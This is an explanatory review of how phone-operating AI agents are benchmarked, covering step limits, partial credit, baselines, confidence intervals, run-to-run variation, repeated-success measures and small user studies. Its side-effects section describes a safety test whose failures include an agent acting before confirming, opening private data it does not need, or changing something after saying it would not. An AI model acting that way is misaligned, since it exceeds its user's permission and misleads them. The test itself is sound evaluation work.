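ProBench also ends an attempt after the agent repeats the same action five times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 130 of the 217 tasks. It declared only 13 of those finished, the repetition rule stopped it in 58, and it used up its 15 steps in the other 59. Yang and colleagues don't separate tasks that the agent completed without stopping in time from tasks it never completed, so some of the 59 may have been complete already, and others might have succeeded with a longer limit.

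A single step can also include more for some agents than for others. M3A can type into a search box and press Enter in one action. On the SPA-Bench tasks it completed, it took 0.92 times as many steps as the human on average, partly because of such combined actions and partly because of shortcuts. It can therefore do more within the same step limit than an agent that has to type and press Enter separately.

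### Partial credit

Most of these tests score a task as either complete or incomplete, so an agent that fills the basket correctly but fails at the payment page gets the same score as one that opens the wrong app. Wu and colleagues also report a partial score, which is the share of a task's conditions that the agent met, whether or not it declared the task finished.

The gap between the success rate and the partial score is largest on the 60 long tasks, which take at least 20 steps. One of them asks the agent to search for four books in a reading app and follow each author. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 15% of the long tasks but met 45% of the conditions. About 3 of the 30 extra points come from late stops, which the success rate does not count, and the other 27 come from tasks that the agent only partly completed. On the basic set, where the tasks are much shorter, the agent completed 61% of the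 tasks and met 65% of the conditions.

A partial score is useful to developers because it shows progress on tasks that no agent can finish yet. It is a weaker measure of how useful the agent is to the person who gave the command. An agent that fills a basket and leaves the payment to the user has saved some work, but if it sends an email to the right person without the attachment, the user has to write again and apologise. A score that counts every condition equally doesn't reflect this difference.

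### Unwanted side effects

An agent can complete a task and still make a mistake elsewhere, such as ordering a second pizza or messaging the wrong person. Most success rules check only for the changes the user asked for, so they miss these mistakes unless someone anticipated them.

*PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a test from the Chinese technology company Tencent, checks for some side effects directly. Its agents can use command lines and outside tools as well as apps, and the software logs every action. For ordinary tasks, checking programs use the log and the phone's data to confirm, for example, that the agent sent an email to the right address or created the right calendar event. PhoneHarness completed 75.0% of 124 such tasks, compared with 62.1% for Seed2.0-Pro without it.

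The team also looked for the cause of each failed run, and counted errors in the checking program among the possible causes. This can uncover successes that the program wrongly marked as failures, but not failures that it wrongly marked as successes, because nobody examined the passed runs in the same way.

A separate set of 30 tasks tests how the agent handles risky requests. The researchers labelled each request as safe to carry out, as needing the user's confirmation first, or as something the agent should never do on its own. The agent fails if the programs find that it acted before confirming, opened private data it didn't need, sent information to the wrong people, or changed something after saying it wouldn't.

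Four pairs of models, each with one planning and the other operating the screen, refused dangerous actions 80% to 90% of the time. With 30 tasks, the highest and lowest rates differ by three refusals. Li and colleagues report these rates separately from the success rates, because an agent that never refuses might complete more tasks and also do more damage.

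## Baselines, repeated runs and margins of error

On the 278 single commands, GptVoiceTasker's lead ranged from 5 to about 60 points, depending on which system Vu and colleagues compared it with. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret the size of an improvement.

An agent may beat an older system only because language models have improved. Comparing it with the same model given a plain prompt shows what the developers' own work added. A comparison with the strongest current agent is most useful to someone choosing between agents, while someone deciding whether to use one at all needs a comparison with people doing the same tasks.

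### The baseline for GptVoiceTasker's whole tasks

For the 140 whole tasks, Vu and colleagues kept only one baseline, an earlier method designed for requests about a single screen. They upgraded it to GPT-4 and queried it again after every action so that it could work through longer tasks. It completed 79 tasks (56.4%), compared with GptVoiceTasker's 120 (85.7%).

The baseline sometimes got stuck in a loop, for example by repeatedly tapping the title of the Settings app. It also failed because it didn't check whether a screen could scroll, or whether it had selected a text box before typing. GptVoiceTasker keeps a record of its earlier steps and checks for such errors, though a method for single screens would hardly need either feature. The two systems were only 5 points apart on single commands, so most of the 29-point gap on whole tasks probably comes from the record and the checks rather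 than from a better understanding of requests.

The comparison with the earlier method is good evidence that a phone agent needs to remember what it has done, but weaker evidence that GptVoiceTasker was the best agent of its time. Vu and colleagues call the earlier method inadequate for multi-step tasks. They name two agents that could do such tasks, AutoDroid and AutoTask, but tested neither.

### Prompt2Task's jump from 22% to 95%

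Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested *Prompt2Task*, a system that searches the web for tutorials, turns them into steps and carries these out on a phone, asking the user for help when it is unsure. They used 2,500 written requests, with 25 wordings for each of 100 tasks in Chinese apps and phone settings. The system's success rate was 95.24%, compared with 22.28% for the baseline.

In the baseline, GPT-4 wrote a list of steps from the request alone, and simple software looked for on-screen items whose text matched exactly. If GPT-4 wrote "tap Wi-Fi" and the phone's menu said "WLAN", the software would find nothing to tap. The published results for the intermediate versions show where the improvement came from.

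| Version | Success rate | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.28% | |
| Prompt2Task on its own | 60.80% | 38.52 |
| With knowledge from earlier tasks | 78.16% | 17.36 |
| With users supplying essential details | 90.68% | 12.52 |
| With users helping wherever it was useful | 95.24% | 4.56 |

Only about half of the 73-point gain comes from Prompt2Task working alone. The result in the third row depends on the test design. Each task appeared in 25 wordings in random order, so the system had usually processed the same task before in other words, and the baseline had no way to benefit from this. In the last two rows, a person helped Prompt2Task an average of 0.42 and 0.69 times per task, while the baseline received no help.

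Huang and colleagues also tried two stronger baselines on the 100 tasks, giving every system correct written steps. LLM4Mobile completed 23% and AdbGPT 36%, while Prompt2Task completed 62% without help, 26 points more than the best baseline. LLM4Mobile appears to be the same single-screen method that scored 56.4% in the GptVoiceTasker test. If so, a baseline's score can vary widely between sets of tasks.

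### Percentage points and per cent

A rise in success rate from 20% to 30% is an increase of 10 percentage points, or 50 per cent of the starting value. People often confuse the two measures. Song and colleagues, for example, tested VisionTasker on 470 single steps from recordings and reported an improvement of "over 15%" on the baselines. VisionTasker made 155 errors and the better baseline made 226, so their success rates were 67.0% and 51.9%. The gap is 15.1 percentage points, or 29 per cent more successes.

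| Comparison | From | To | Percentage points | More successes | Fewer failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionTasker, single steps | 51.9% | 67.0% | 15.1 | 29% | 31% |
| GptVoiceTasker, whole tasks | 56.4% | 85.7% | 29.3 | 52% | 67% |
| Prompt2Task on its own | 22.3% | 60.8% | 38.5 | 173% | 50% |
| Prompt2Task with full help | 22.3% | 95.2% | 73.0 | 327% | 94% |

A low baseline makes an increase in successes look very large. Prompt2Task on its own nearly tripled the number of successes but still failed almost four requests in ten.

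### A simpler version as the baseline

Developers can learn more by removing parts of their own system. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* with mobile-use, Minitap's product that divides each task among five cooperating language-model agents. On 90 AndroidWorld tasks, the full system completed 79.4%. A single agent with the same main model but none of the extras, such as checks on typed text, completed 41.7%, and a single agent with the extras completed 53.3%.

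The ranking changed on a second test of 62 short tasks in simple web pages. The single agent with the extras completed 78.2%, the full five-agent system 70.2%, and the plain agent 50.0%. The five-agent system looks 20 points better than the plain agent but 8 points worse than the single agent with the extras, although the 8-point difference could be chance.

### People as the baseline

Song and colleagues had 12 people try the same 147 tasks they gave VisionTasker, all in apps popular in China. The tasks took 2 to 13 steps and averaged 4.7. The people were 22 to 35 years old, had at least a bachelor's degree and used their phones for more than two hours a day. They worked on the same Huawei phone, with the apps already logged in, and one of the researchers was there to help. The researchers told them to use as few steps as possible, but they could skip anything they didn't know how to do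 and stop at any time.

The study lasted about 70 minutes, so participants had less than half a minute per task if they all attempted all 147. They completed 87% on average, and might have completed more with extra time or a search engine.

| Type of task | Definition | Tasks | People | VisionTasker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive | 11 or 12 people completed it | 109 | Not stated, but at least 92% | 82% |
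| Familiar | 6 to 10 people completed it | 21 | Not stated | 67% |
| Unfamiliar | 5 or fewer people completed it | 17 | 26% | 47% |
| All | | 147 | 87% | 76% |

Song and colleagues conclude that VisionTasker has an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, where it completed 8 of the 17. But they defined "unfamiliar" by the failures of the same 12 people they compared it with, so the people could not have scored above 5 out of 12, or 42%, on these tasks. If they had instead chosen the 36 tasks that VisionTasker failed, the agent would have scored zero and the people would have won easily. A fairer method would use six people's results to choose the unfamiliar tasks and compare the agent with the other six.

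Song and colleagues also report that VisionTasker reached 94% when they added demonstrations, above the 87% that people reached. One of the researchers carried out by hand each of the 36 tasks the agent had failed, and the agent then tried again with a written description of the steps. The people were not given a second attempt or a description of the steps.

The human score also depends on who is tested. Huang and colleagues recruited six skilled phone users aged 18 to 40 and six less skilled ones aged 50 to 69 to do tasks by hand on their own phones. They could search online or ask someone, but had to finish within ten minutes. The skilled users completed 37 of 48 tasks (77%) and the less skilled users 32 of 48 (67%). Many of the tasks were in little-known apps, and the participants had suggested half of the tasks after the researchers encouraged them to think of hard ones.

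In the Prompt2Task study, each group completed 47 of 48 tasks on the first attempt. Participants helped the system about once per task, so the study compares people working alone with people working with an agent.

The human baseline on AndroidWorld is 80%. By November 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard listed five agents at 100%, so scoring above the human baseline no longer distinguishes an agent from its competitors.

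### The margin of error around a success rate

If Vu and colleagues had drawn a different 140 tasks from the same collection, GptVoiceTasker would probably have completed a few more or a few fewer than 120. A confidence interval shows how far the true success rate could plausibly be from the measured one. For success rates, the Wilson interval works well even with few tasks or scores near 100%. It has a centre and a margin on either side:

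centre = (p + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n)

margin = z / (1 + z² / n) × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)

Here p is the measured success rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% interval. For 120 successes out of 140, p is 0.857 and z² / n is 0.0274, which gives:

centre = (0.857 + 0.0137) / 1.0274 = 0.848

margin = (1.96 / 1.0274) × √(0.000875 + 0.000049) = 0.058

The interval therefore runs from 79.0% to 90.6%. Its centre is slightly below 85.7% because the formula shifts every result a little towards 50%, and by more when there are fewer tasks.

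| Result | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GptVoiceTasker, whole tasks | 120 of 140 | 85.7% | 79.0–90.6% |
| Earlier GPT-4 method, whole tasks | 79 of 140 | 56.4% | 48.2–64.4% |
| GptVoiceTasker, single commands | 235 of 278 | 84.5% | 79.8–88.3% |
| VisionTasker, all tasks | 111 of 147 | 75.5% | 68.0–81.8% |
| VisionTasker, unfamiliar tasks | 8 of 17 | 47.1% | 26.2–69.0% |
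| A perfect score on AndroidWorld | 116 of 116 | 100% | 96.8–100% |

The intervals for GptVoiceTasker and its baseline are far apart, so luck in the choice of tasks can't explain the gap. VisionTasker's interval on the 17 unfamiliar tasks is wide enough to extend down to the 26% that people scored. Halving a margin of error takes about four times as many tasks, or about 560 for GptVoiceTasker.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which tasks were sampled. All 140 tasks came from Google's apps, so the interval can't be used to predict how well the agent would do in a banking app. It also doesn't account for a lenient success rule or a judge's mistakes.

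### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, comparing their intervals wastes information, because some tasks are hard for both. Paired tests such as McNemar's, which the ElderBench researchers used for their rewritten requests, avoid this. The formula for McNemar's test is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of tasks that only the first agent completed, and c is the number that only the second completed. If the agents were equally good, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

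Vu and colleagues didn't publish b, the number of tasks only GptVoiceTasker completed, or c, the number only the baseline completed, but their totals set limits on both. GptVoiceTasker completed 41 more tasks than the baseline, so b − c is 41. It failed only 20 tasks, so c is at most 20 and b is at most 61. McNemar's statistic, (b − c)² / (b + c), therefore lies between 41² / 81 = 20.8 and 41² / 41 = 41. Even at the lowest value, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries if the two systems were equally likely to succeed.

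The smaller gap on single commands is less certain. GptVoiceTasker got 235 of 278 commands right and the earlier GPT-4 method got 222. Whether that difference of 13 could be luck depends on how many of the 43 commands GptVoiceTasker missed were ones the earlier method got right. If there were none, McNemar's test gives a statistic of 13, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If there were 16 or more, the statistic falls below 3.84 and the difference could be luck. Publishing the outcome of every command for both systems would settle this.

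Two reasonable statistical methods can also disagree about whether an improvement is real. Favreau and colleagues compared their system before and after changes meant to make it more reliable, running each version twice on 92 short web tasks. The new version scored 7.1 points higher. McNemar's test gave a 3.5% probability of such a gap arising by chance alone, which is below the usual 5% threshold for a real difference. But the confidence interval ran from −0.5 to +14.7 points, which includes zero. The methods possibly disagree because two runs of the same task aren't independent evidence, and each method may treat them differently.

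The new version's score on AndroidWorld rose much more, from 83.2% to 98.0%, although the task details differed between runs. The developers had made 27 rounds of changes using AndroidWorld tasks and never used the web tasks during development, so some of the larger gain may be specific to AndroidWorld.

### Running the same test again

The same agent can score differently on the same tasks from one run to the next. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran six agents four times each on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, with the same software, starting state and random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).

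| Agent | Tasks completed in each run | Average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 77, 74, 76, 79 | 66.0% | 4.3 points |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 74, 74, 74, 74 | 63.8% | 0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 73, 71, 68, 71 | 61.0% | 4.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66, 61, 60, 63 | 53.9% | 5.2 points |
| MAI-UI-8B | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 51.7% | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 46, 46, 46, 47 | 39.9% | 0.9 points |

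Qwen3-VL-8B was five points ahead of MAI-UI-8B in Lim and colleagues' first run, but the two tied in the third. Two agents each got the same total in every run, though they may have completed different tasks each time, since the totals don't show which tasks succeeded.

Lim and colleagues give several reasons why fixed seeds didn't remove the variation. The seed doesn't control how fast the simulated phone draws its screens, so a screenshot may catch an animation halfway through. Earlier tasks leave traces, such as permission requests and the order of recently used apps. The computers running the model process requests in batches, and which requests share a batch can slightly change the rounding in the calculations, sometimes enough to change the model's answer.

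Other tests found similar or larger variation. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) attributes some gaps between its own scores and leaderboard scores to random variation, and reports standard deviations of 4.9 points on AndroidWorld and 0.7 on MobileWorld. With a standard deviation of 4.9 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least five points about half the time.

More runs make it possible to detect smaller differences between agents. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* reports eight runs on a selected set of tasks, scored by how far agents progressed through each task. GUI-Owl-7B averaged 19.0% and UI-TARS-1.5 17.7%. The gap is only about 1.3 points, but the intervals for the two averages don't overlap.

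Repeating a test in one laboratory doesn't show all the ways its result can vary. MAI-UI-8B completed 51.7% of AndroidWorld in all four of Lim and colleagues' runs, but the public leaderboard lists it at 70.7%. The 19-point gap must come mostly from differences in the set-up, such as the prompt or the software around the model.

### Succeeding every time

Someone who orders pizza through a phone agent every Friday cares more about whether it will work each time than about its average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term outcome consistency for whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails when it repeats a task. A common measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k tries. To estimate it, researchers run each task several times, calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and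 average that share over the tasks. If an agent succeeded in four of five runs of a task, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so its pass^3 for that task is 40%.

Vu and colleagues report a single result for each of their 140 tasks. The table shows three hypothetical agents that would all average 85.7% on such a test.

| Agent | One try | Three in a row | Five in a row | Ten in a row |
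|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an 85.7% chance on every task | 85.7% | 63.0% | 46.3% | 21.4% |
| Always completes 100 tasks, and has a 50% chance on the other 40 | 85.7% | 75.0% | 72.3% | 71.5% |
| Always completes the same 120 tasks and always fails the other 20 | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

An agent that sometimes fails at every task would let its user down on any of them sooner or later. If an agent always failed at the same 20 tasks, its user could learn to avoid those and rely on it for everything else. A single run can't distinguish between these agents, so GptVoiceTasker's chance of succeeding five times in a row on the same task could be anywhere from 46% to 86%.

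Results from repeated runs of real agents usually fall between the extremes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) measured this on OSWorld, the desktop test, and Favreau and colleagues did the same on AndroidWorld. The last column shows what the score would be if the agent had the same chance of success on every task.

| Agent | Test | Tries | Average | Succeeded every time | With equal chances |
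|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitap, first version | AndroidWorld | 2 | 83.2% | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Minitap, final version | AndroidWorld | 3 | 98.0% | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld | 3 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | OSWorld | 3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | OSWorld | 3 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

The desktop agents are far more consistent across repeated runs than they would be if every task had the same chance of success, because some tasks are easy for them and others are nearly impossible. They are still much less reliable than their average success rates suggest. Over ten tries, Agent S3 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time.

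The first version of Minitap's system completed 88 of the 116 tasks in both runs, 17 in only one, and 11 in neither. Each run used new names and dates, so some of the 17 may have failed once because that run's details were harder.

A reported success rate can depend on whether an agent must complete a task every time or only at least once. Favreau and colleagues report 100% on AndroidWorld in their title, counting every task that their final system, Minitap, completed at least once in three tries. Their comparison table sets this beside other developers' results, most of them from a single try. Extra tries can add about four points: Midscene.js, another agent on the leaderboard, reports 93.1% with one try, 95.7% with two and 97.4% with three. The fairer figure for Minitap is its average of 98.0%, which is still excellent.

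A perfect score from one run can also come from an imperfect agent. In Minitap's final test, seven tasks each failed once in three tries. If each of those tasks fails a third of the time and the others never fail, about one complete run in 17 would be perfect. A developer who ran the test 20 times and published the best run would have roughly a 70% chance of reporting 100%. All five perfect scores on the leaderboard come from single runs, and a single score doesn't show whether that run was the developer's first attempt.

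Making a model less random doesn't reliably help it complete a task on every run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from how three smaller models choose their words. The share of tasks completed three times out of three rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Clearer instructions helped more consistently. Rewriting the tasks to spell out what counted as success raised this share from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude, though only from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi.

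## User studies and the calculation of time saved

Researchers test whether a phone agent saves time by timing people as they do similar tasks with the agent and with another method. The result depends on who takes part, how much practice they get and what the other method is.

### How many people take part

Studies of how people use technology are usually small. Caine (2016) counted the participants in every paper from the 2014 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*. The most common number was 12 and the median was 18. The median was 12 participants in *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a survey of tools that use language models to help people work with charts. *A Guide to Evaluating the Experience of Media and Arts Technology* (2023) recommends at least 10 people for each version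 in a comparison.

A study with twelve people is often enough to find a tool's most obvious problems, but it can reliably detect only large differences between tools. The effect size is the average difference divided by its standard deviation, which measures how much the difference varies from person to person. If a new tool saves people 50 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100 seconds, the effect size is 0.5. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual labels of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

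| People | Design | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | Two separate groups | 0.5 |
| 34 | Within-subject | 0.5 |
| 24 | Within-subject, four versions compared in pairs | 0.73 |
| 18 | Within-subject, two tools | 0.7 |
| 10 | Within-subject, two tools | 1.0 |

The figures for 128 and 34 people come from *Bloom* (2025), a study of using language models to help people change their behaviour. The figure for 24 people comes from *Visualizing Placement Proposals for Window Arrangement in Mixed Reality* (2026). Those researchers compared six pairs of versions and required stronger evidence for each comparison, because making more comparisons increases the likelihood of finding a difference by chance. The last two rows come from the standard calculation for a single comparison.

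In-person within-subject experiments at CHI averaged 17 people. Caine calculates that a study of this size has a 49% chance of detecting a large effect. However, 49% matches an effect size of 0.5, which most researchers call medium, and the chance of detecting an effect size of 0.8 is about 87%. Either way, many studies of this size will miss differences that would matter to users.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the differences they detect. With 17 people, a difference is statistically significant only if the measured effect size is at least 0.51. If the true effect size is 0.5, every study that finds a significant improvement will therefore overestimate it. Researchers can avoid this by calculating in advance how many people they need, but Ortloff and colleagues cite a count of 519 experimental papers at CHI, of which only 5 had done so.

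### Comparing tools fairly

The table shows why researchers like within-subject studies, in which every participant uses every tool. Suppose one person takes 200 seconds with an old tool and 150 with a new one, and another takes 80 and 60. Both save 25%. If the slower person had tried only the new tool and the faster person only the old one, the new tool would seem to take nearly twice as long. Studies that give each tool to a separate group need large groups so that such differences between people even out.

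When each participant uses several tools, using one affects how they do with the next, because they get better at the task or get tired. Researchers deal with this by varying the order, which they call counterbalancing. Three tools can come in six orders, so 18 participants can cover each order three times. Giving people a different task with each tool also helps, because someone who has just ordered a pizza knows where the buttons are.

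Participants' experience can affect the measured time savings. People can talk to a phone agent in ordinary language straight away, but an older voice-control program may require set phrases that take time to learn. A study of beginners will therefore show a larger advantage for the agent than a study of people who have used the older program for years. Each result is valid for the group studied.

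A time limit keeps a participant who gets stuck from spending half an hour on a single button, but researchers then have to decide how to count the attempts they stop. Leaving those attempts out makes the tool that people got stuck on look better than it was. If researchers instead count the time up to the limit, the average includes times from unfinished attempts.

### Questionnaires

People can finish quickly with a tool and still dislike it, so most studies add a questionnaire. The System Usability Scale has ten statements, and people say how far they agree with each on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the statements are positive, such as finding the system easy to use, and half are negative. The score is:

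usability score = 2.5 × (sum of (answer − 1) for positive statements + sum of (5 − answer) for negative statements)

Someone who answers 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one gives a score of 2.5 × 30 = 75. Scores run from 0 to 100 but aren't percentages, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that 75% of people liked the product. A typical product scores around 68.

The NASA-TLX questionnaire measures how demanding a task felt. People rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they did.

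Participants who know which tool the researchers built may rate it more kindly on questionnaires out of politeness, so it is good practice not to tell them.

### GptVoiceTasker's user study

Vu and colleagues compared GptVoiceTasker with two older ways of controlling a phone by voice, Google's Voice Access and Voicify.

The researchers recruited 18 students from their university, aged 18 to 31, with an average age of about 26. Eight were bachelor's students in IT and business, four were master's students in IT and six were PhD candidates.

 

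Eight of the participants were native English speakers and the others spoke it well. Some had used assistants such as Siri, but none had controlled a phone's apps by voice. Vu and colleagues chose beginners to test how easy each tool was to learn.

The participants watched introductory videos and practised with every tool by searching for an exercise in a workout app. They then did six tasks on an Android phone without help from the researchers, who varied the order of tasks and tools and didn't say which tool was theirs.

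| Task | App | Steps | Steps that GptVoiceTasker automated, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the weather in a city | BOM Weather | 6 | 2.67 |
| Find a song and play it | Apple Music | 6 | 2.00 |
| Write a note and delete it | Notes | 8 | 1.67 |
| Reply to a message and delete the conversation | Messages | 8 | 2.17 |
| Find a pizza store and complete the order | Uber Eats | 10 | 2.50 |
| Create an alarm and save it | Challenges Alarm Clock | 10 | 2.33 |

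Each person did two tasks with each tool, making 108 timings in all and 36 for each tool. Since there were six tasks, only six people did each task with a given tool. The averages in the last column fit this, since each is a whole number of steps divided by six (2.67 is 16 divided by 6, for instance). Comparing the three tools on the pizza order alone would therefore mean comparing three different groups of six people.

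The participants rated GptVoiceTasker far above the other tools.

| | GptVoiceTasker | Voicify | Voice Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 92.5 seconds | 141.9 seconds | 162.2 seconds |
| System Usability Scale | 79.9 | 47.9 | 36.5 |

On the NASA-TLX workload survey, participants also reported less mental demand, time pressure and effort with GptVoiceTasker. Vu and colleagues checked the questionnaire results with the Friedman test, which ranks the tools for each participant and tests whether the rankings differ more than chance would explain. For the usability statements they discuss, such as whether the tool was complex or quick to learn, chance alone would produce differences this large less than one time in 1,000. This is good evidence that beginners found GptVoiceTasker easier to use than the other two tools.

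### Where the 34.85% comes from

The percentage saved is the difference between two average times divided by the time with the older tool:

time saved = (older tool's time − agent's time) / older tool's time

The time saving over Voicify is (141.9 − 92.5) / 141.9 = 34.8%, which differs slightly from the published 34.85% because the two averages are rounded. The saving over Voice Access is (162.2 − 92.5) / 162.2 = 43.0%. The published figure is the more cautious one because it uses Voicify, the faster of the two older tools.

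The abstract says that GptVoiceTasker "boosted task efficiency" by 34.85%. If efficiency means the number of tasks people can do in an hour, the increase is larger. Taking 35% less time than with Voicify means people could do 141.9 / 92.5 = 1.53 times as many tasks in an hour, an increase of 53%. They could do 75% more than with Voice Access.

Calculating the time saved from total times gives long tasks more weight than averaging the percentage saved on each task. Suppose a tool cuts one task from 60 seconds to 30 and another from 300 to 240. The savings are 50% and 20%, which average 35%, but the total falls from 360 seconds to 270, a saving of 25%.

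### What the study doesn't establish

Nobody in the study did the tasks by touch, so the 34.85% figure doesn't show that talking to the phone is quicker than tapping. Vu and colleagues write that people prefer tapping for its speed and accuracy. If tapping through the six tasks took 40 seconds on average, GptVoiceTasker would take more than twice as long, and the 34.85% would still be correct. The figure matters to people who need or want to control a phone by voice.

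Vu and colleagues also report only average times, with no standard deviation, confidence interval or significance test, so it is hard to say how precise the 34.85% is. If the saving against Voicify had a standard deviation of 50 seconds across participants, the 95% interval for the average saving would run from about 25 to 74 seconds, or 17% to 52%. With a standard deviation of 100 seconds, which is possible when some participants get badly stuck, it would run from about zero to 99 seconds.

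The time limit adds to the uncertainty. Vu and colleagues allowed 60 seconds for each step and included the time of any step they cut off. GptVoiceTasker's average works out at under 12 seconds per step, so one extra cut-off step per task would add about 48 seconds, which is close to the whole 49.4-second gap with Voicify. The paper doesn't report how many steps ran out of time or how many tasks people finished with each tool. The cut-offs could also hide part of GptVoiceTasker's advantage, because someone who was stuck after 60 seconds might have needed much longer.

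The maps that the researchers prepared in advance probably also helped, since they let GptVoiceTasker automate an average of 2.2 of the 8 steps. If those steps took no time, the other 5.8 took 16 seconds each. At that rate, all eight would have taken about 128 seconds, a saving of about 10% against Voicify. The automated steps did take some time, so a new user without maps would probably save between 10% and 35%.

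### VASTA and the comparison with touch

An older study, *VASTA* (Rezazadeh Sereshkeh, Leung and colleagues, 2019), compared a voice-operated system with touch. The system, from Samsung's AI research centre in Toronto, learns a task by watching the user do it once. If someone asks for something new, it replies that it doesn't know how and asks the user to show it. Later, the user can ask for the same task in other words or with a detail changed, and the program repeats the recorded taps, using the new detail if there is one.

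Ten people aged 21 to 45 taught VASTA six tasks and then asked for each one again in different words. In three of the tasks they also had to change a detail, such as the size and type of a pizza. The program carried out 53 of the 60 requests correctly (88%).

| Task | Detail changed | Failures out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Find restaurants in Yelp and sort by distance | Yes | 1 |
| Take a picture and send it on WhatsApp | No | 0 |
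| Send a message to a Slack channel | Yes | 2 |
| Send a message to a WhatsApp group | No | 0 |
| Order a pizza from Domino's | Yes | 4 |
| Check grades in a school app | No | 0 |

All seven failures came from tasks with a changed detail, where the success rate was 23 out of 30, or 77%. In the pizza order, VASTA sometimes swapped the size and the type or treated them as one detail. The paper describes three failures in the Slack task when explaining the causes, but its results table lists two. If there were three, the total would be 52 successes out of 60.

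Rezazadeh Sereshkeh and colleagues also timed the demonstrations and the replays, and found no significant difference between the two for five of the six tasks. VASTA saved time when it had to enter a message, because it types the whole text at once, and was slightly slower in the Yelp and camera tasks. With ten people, a test like this can usually detect only a very large difference, so the result doesn't show that the times were equal.

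The program took about 1.5 times as long to replay the pizza order as the person took to demonstrate it by hand. It had to scroll down four times to find the right pizza, and each time it read all the text on the screen. Reading text took up 59% of the replay. Without it, the replay would have taken about 0.6 times as long as the demonstration (0.41 × 1.5), so reading text caused the delay.

These times exclude the teaching step, in which a user does each task by hand once so that VASTA can repeat it. If a replay takes as long as tapping, the user never gets that time back and gains only by having their hands free. Participants still rated VASTA favorably. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.5 to the statement that it was useful for creating automations and 4.2 to the statement that they would use it for their own tasks.

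### Stand-in users

Some studies test a tool on people who are not its intended users. Owusu Ansah, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Insight*, describe an Android service for blind and visually impaired people. It uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to summarise the screen aloud and carry out spoken requests. They compared the service with TalkBack, Google's screen reader, which reads out one item at a time as the user swipes across the screen.

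The 11 participants were sighted students aged 20 to 30 from a university class on human-computer interaction, and they received extra course credit. The researchers asked them to look away from the phone while they raised the media volume in Settings and checked what was in an Amazon shopping cart. They did both tasks with each service. Owusu Ansah and colleagues report that Insight cut task time by 26% to 29%.

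A sighted student who has never used TalkBack is a poor substitute for a blind person who uses it every day. The student has to learn the gestures during the test, which makes TalkBack look slow. An experienced user would probably be much quicker with it and save less time by switching to a phone agent. The student also has the advantage of knowing roughly what a settings page looks like, which many blind people do not. The results may be closer to the experience of someone who has recently lost their sight, but no such person took part.

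Such stand-ins are unusual in this field. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021) reviews 477 papers with user studies, and 430 of them (90.1%) included disabled or older people. Median sample sizes were small, between 9 and 28 depending on the group. Insight's 11 participants were not blind, but 11 would have been an ordinary number for a study with blind participants.

Owusu Ansah and colleagues also don't report which service people used first. If most began with TalkBack, they already knew where to find the cart when they tried Insight. The participants knew which service the researchers had built, since one said "Your app was more natural". Background noise in the campus library sometimes interfered with speech recognition, which may have counted against Insight.

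Participants took from 75 to nearly 500 seconds to do the shopping task with TalkBack. With 11 people, one slow participant can change the average a lot. If ten people averaged 150 seconds and one took 500, the overall average would be 182 seconds. A service that averaged 131 seconds would then appear to save 28%, but only 13% if the slowest person's TalkBack time were left out. Owusu Ansah and colleagues don't give the average times or say whether their percentages compare averages or medians.

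The paper reports that 92% of participants found Insight easy to use and 8% found TalkBack easy. These percentages fit 12 participants, not 11, because 10 out of 11 is 91% and 1 out of 11 is 9%.

Owusu Ansah and colleagues acknowledge that sighted volunteers lack the experience of blind users. They nevertheless conclude that services like Insight "significantly enhance mobile usability" for blind and visually impaired people, a claim the study didn't test. They also cite GptVoiceTasker's saving as a 34.9% gain in "real-world task efficiency" without mentioning that the comparison was with Voicify.

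### Failed attempts and corrections

Average times usually describe what happens when things go reasonably well. When an agent fails, the user has to notice, undo any damage and do the task by hand. The expected time for a task is then:

expected time = agent's time + failure rate × (time to notice and undo the mistake + time by hand)

Suppose a task takes 60 seconds by hand and 40 seconds with an agent, and that noticing and undoing a mistake takes 30 seconds.

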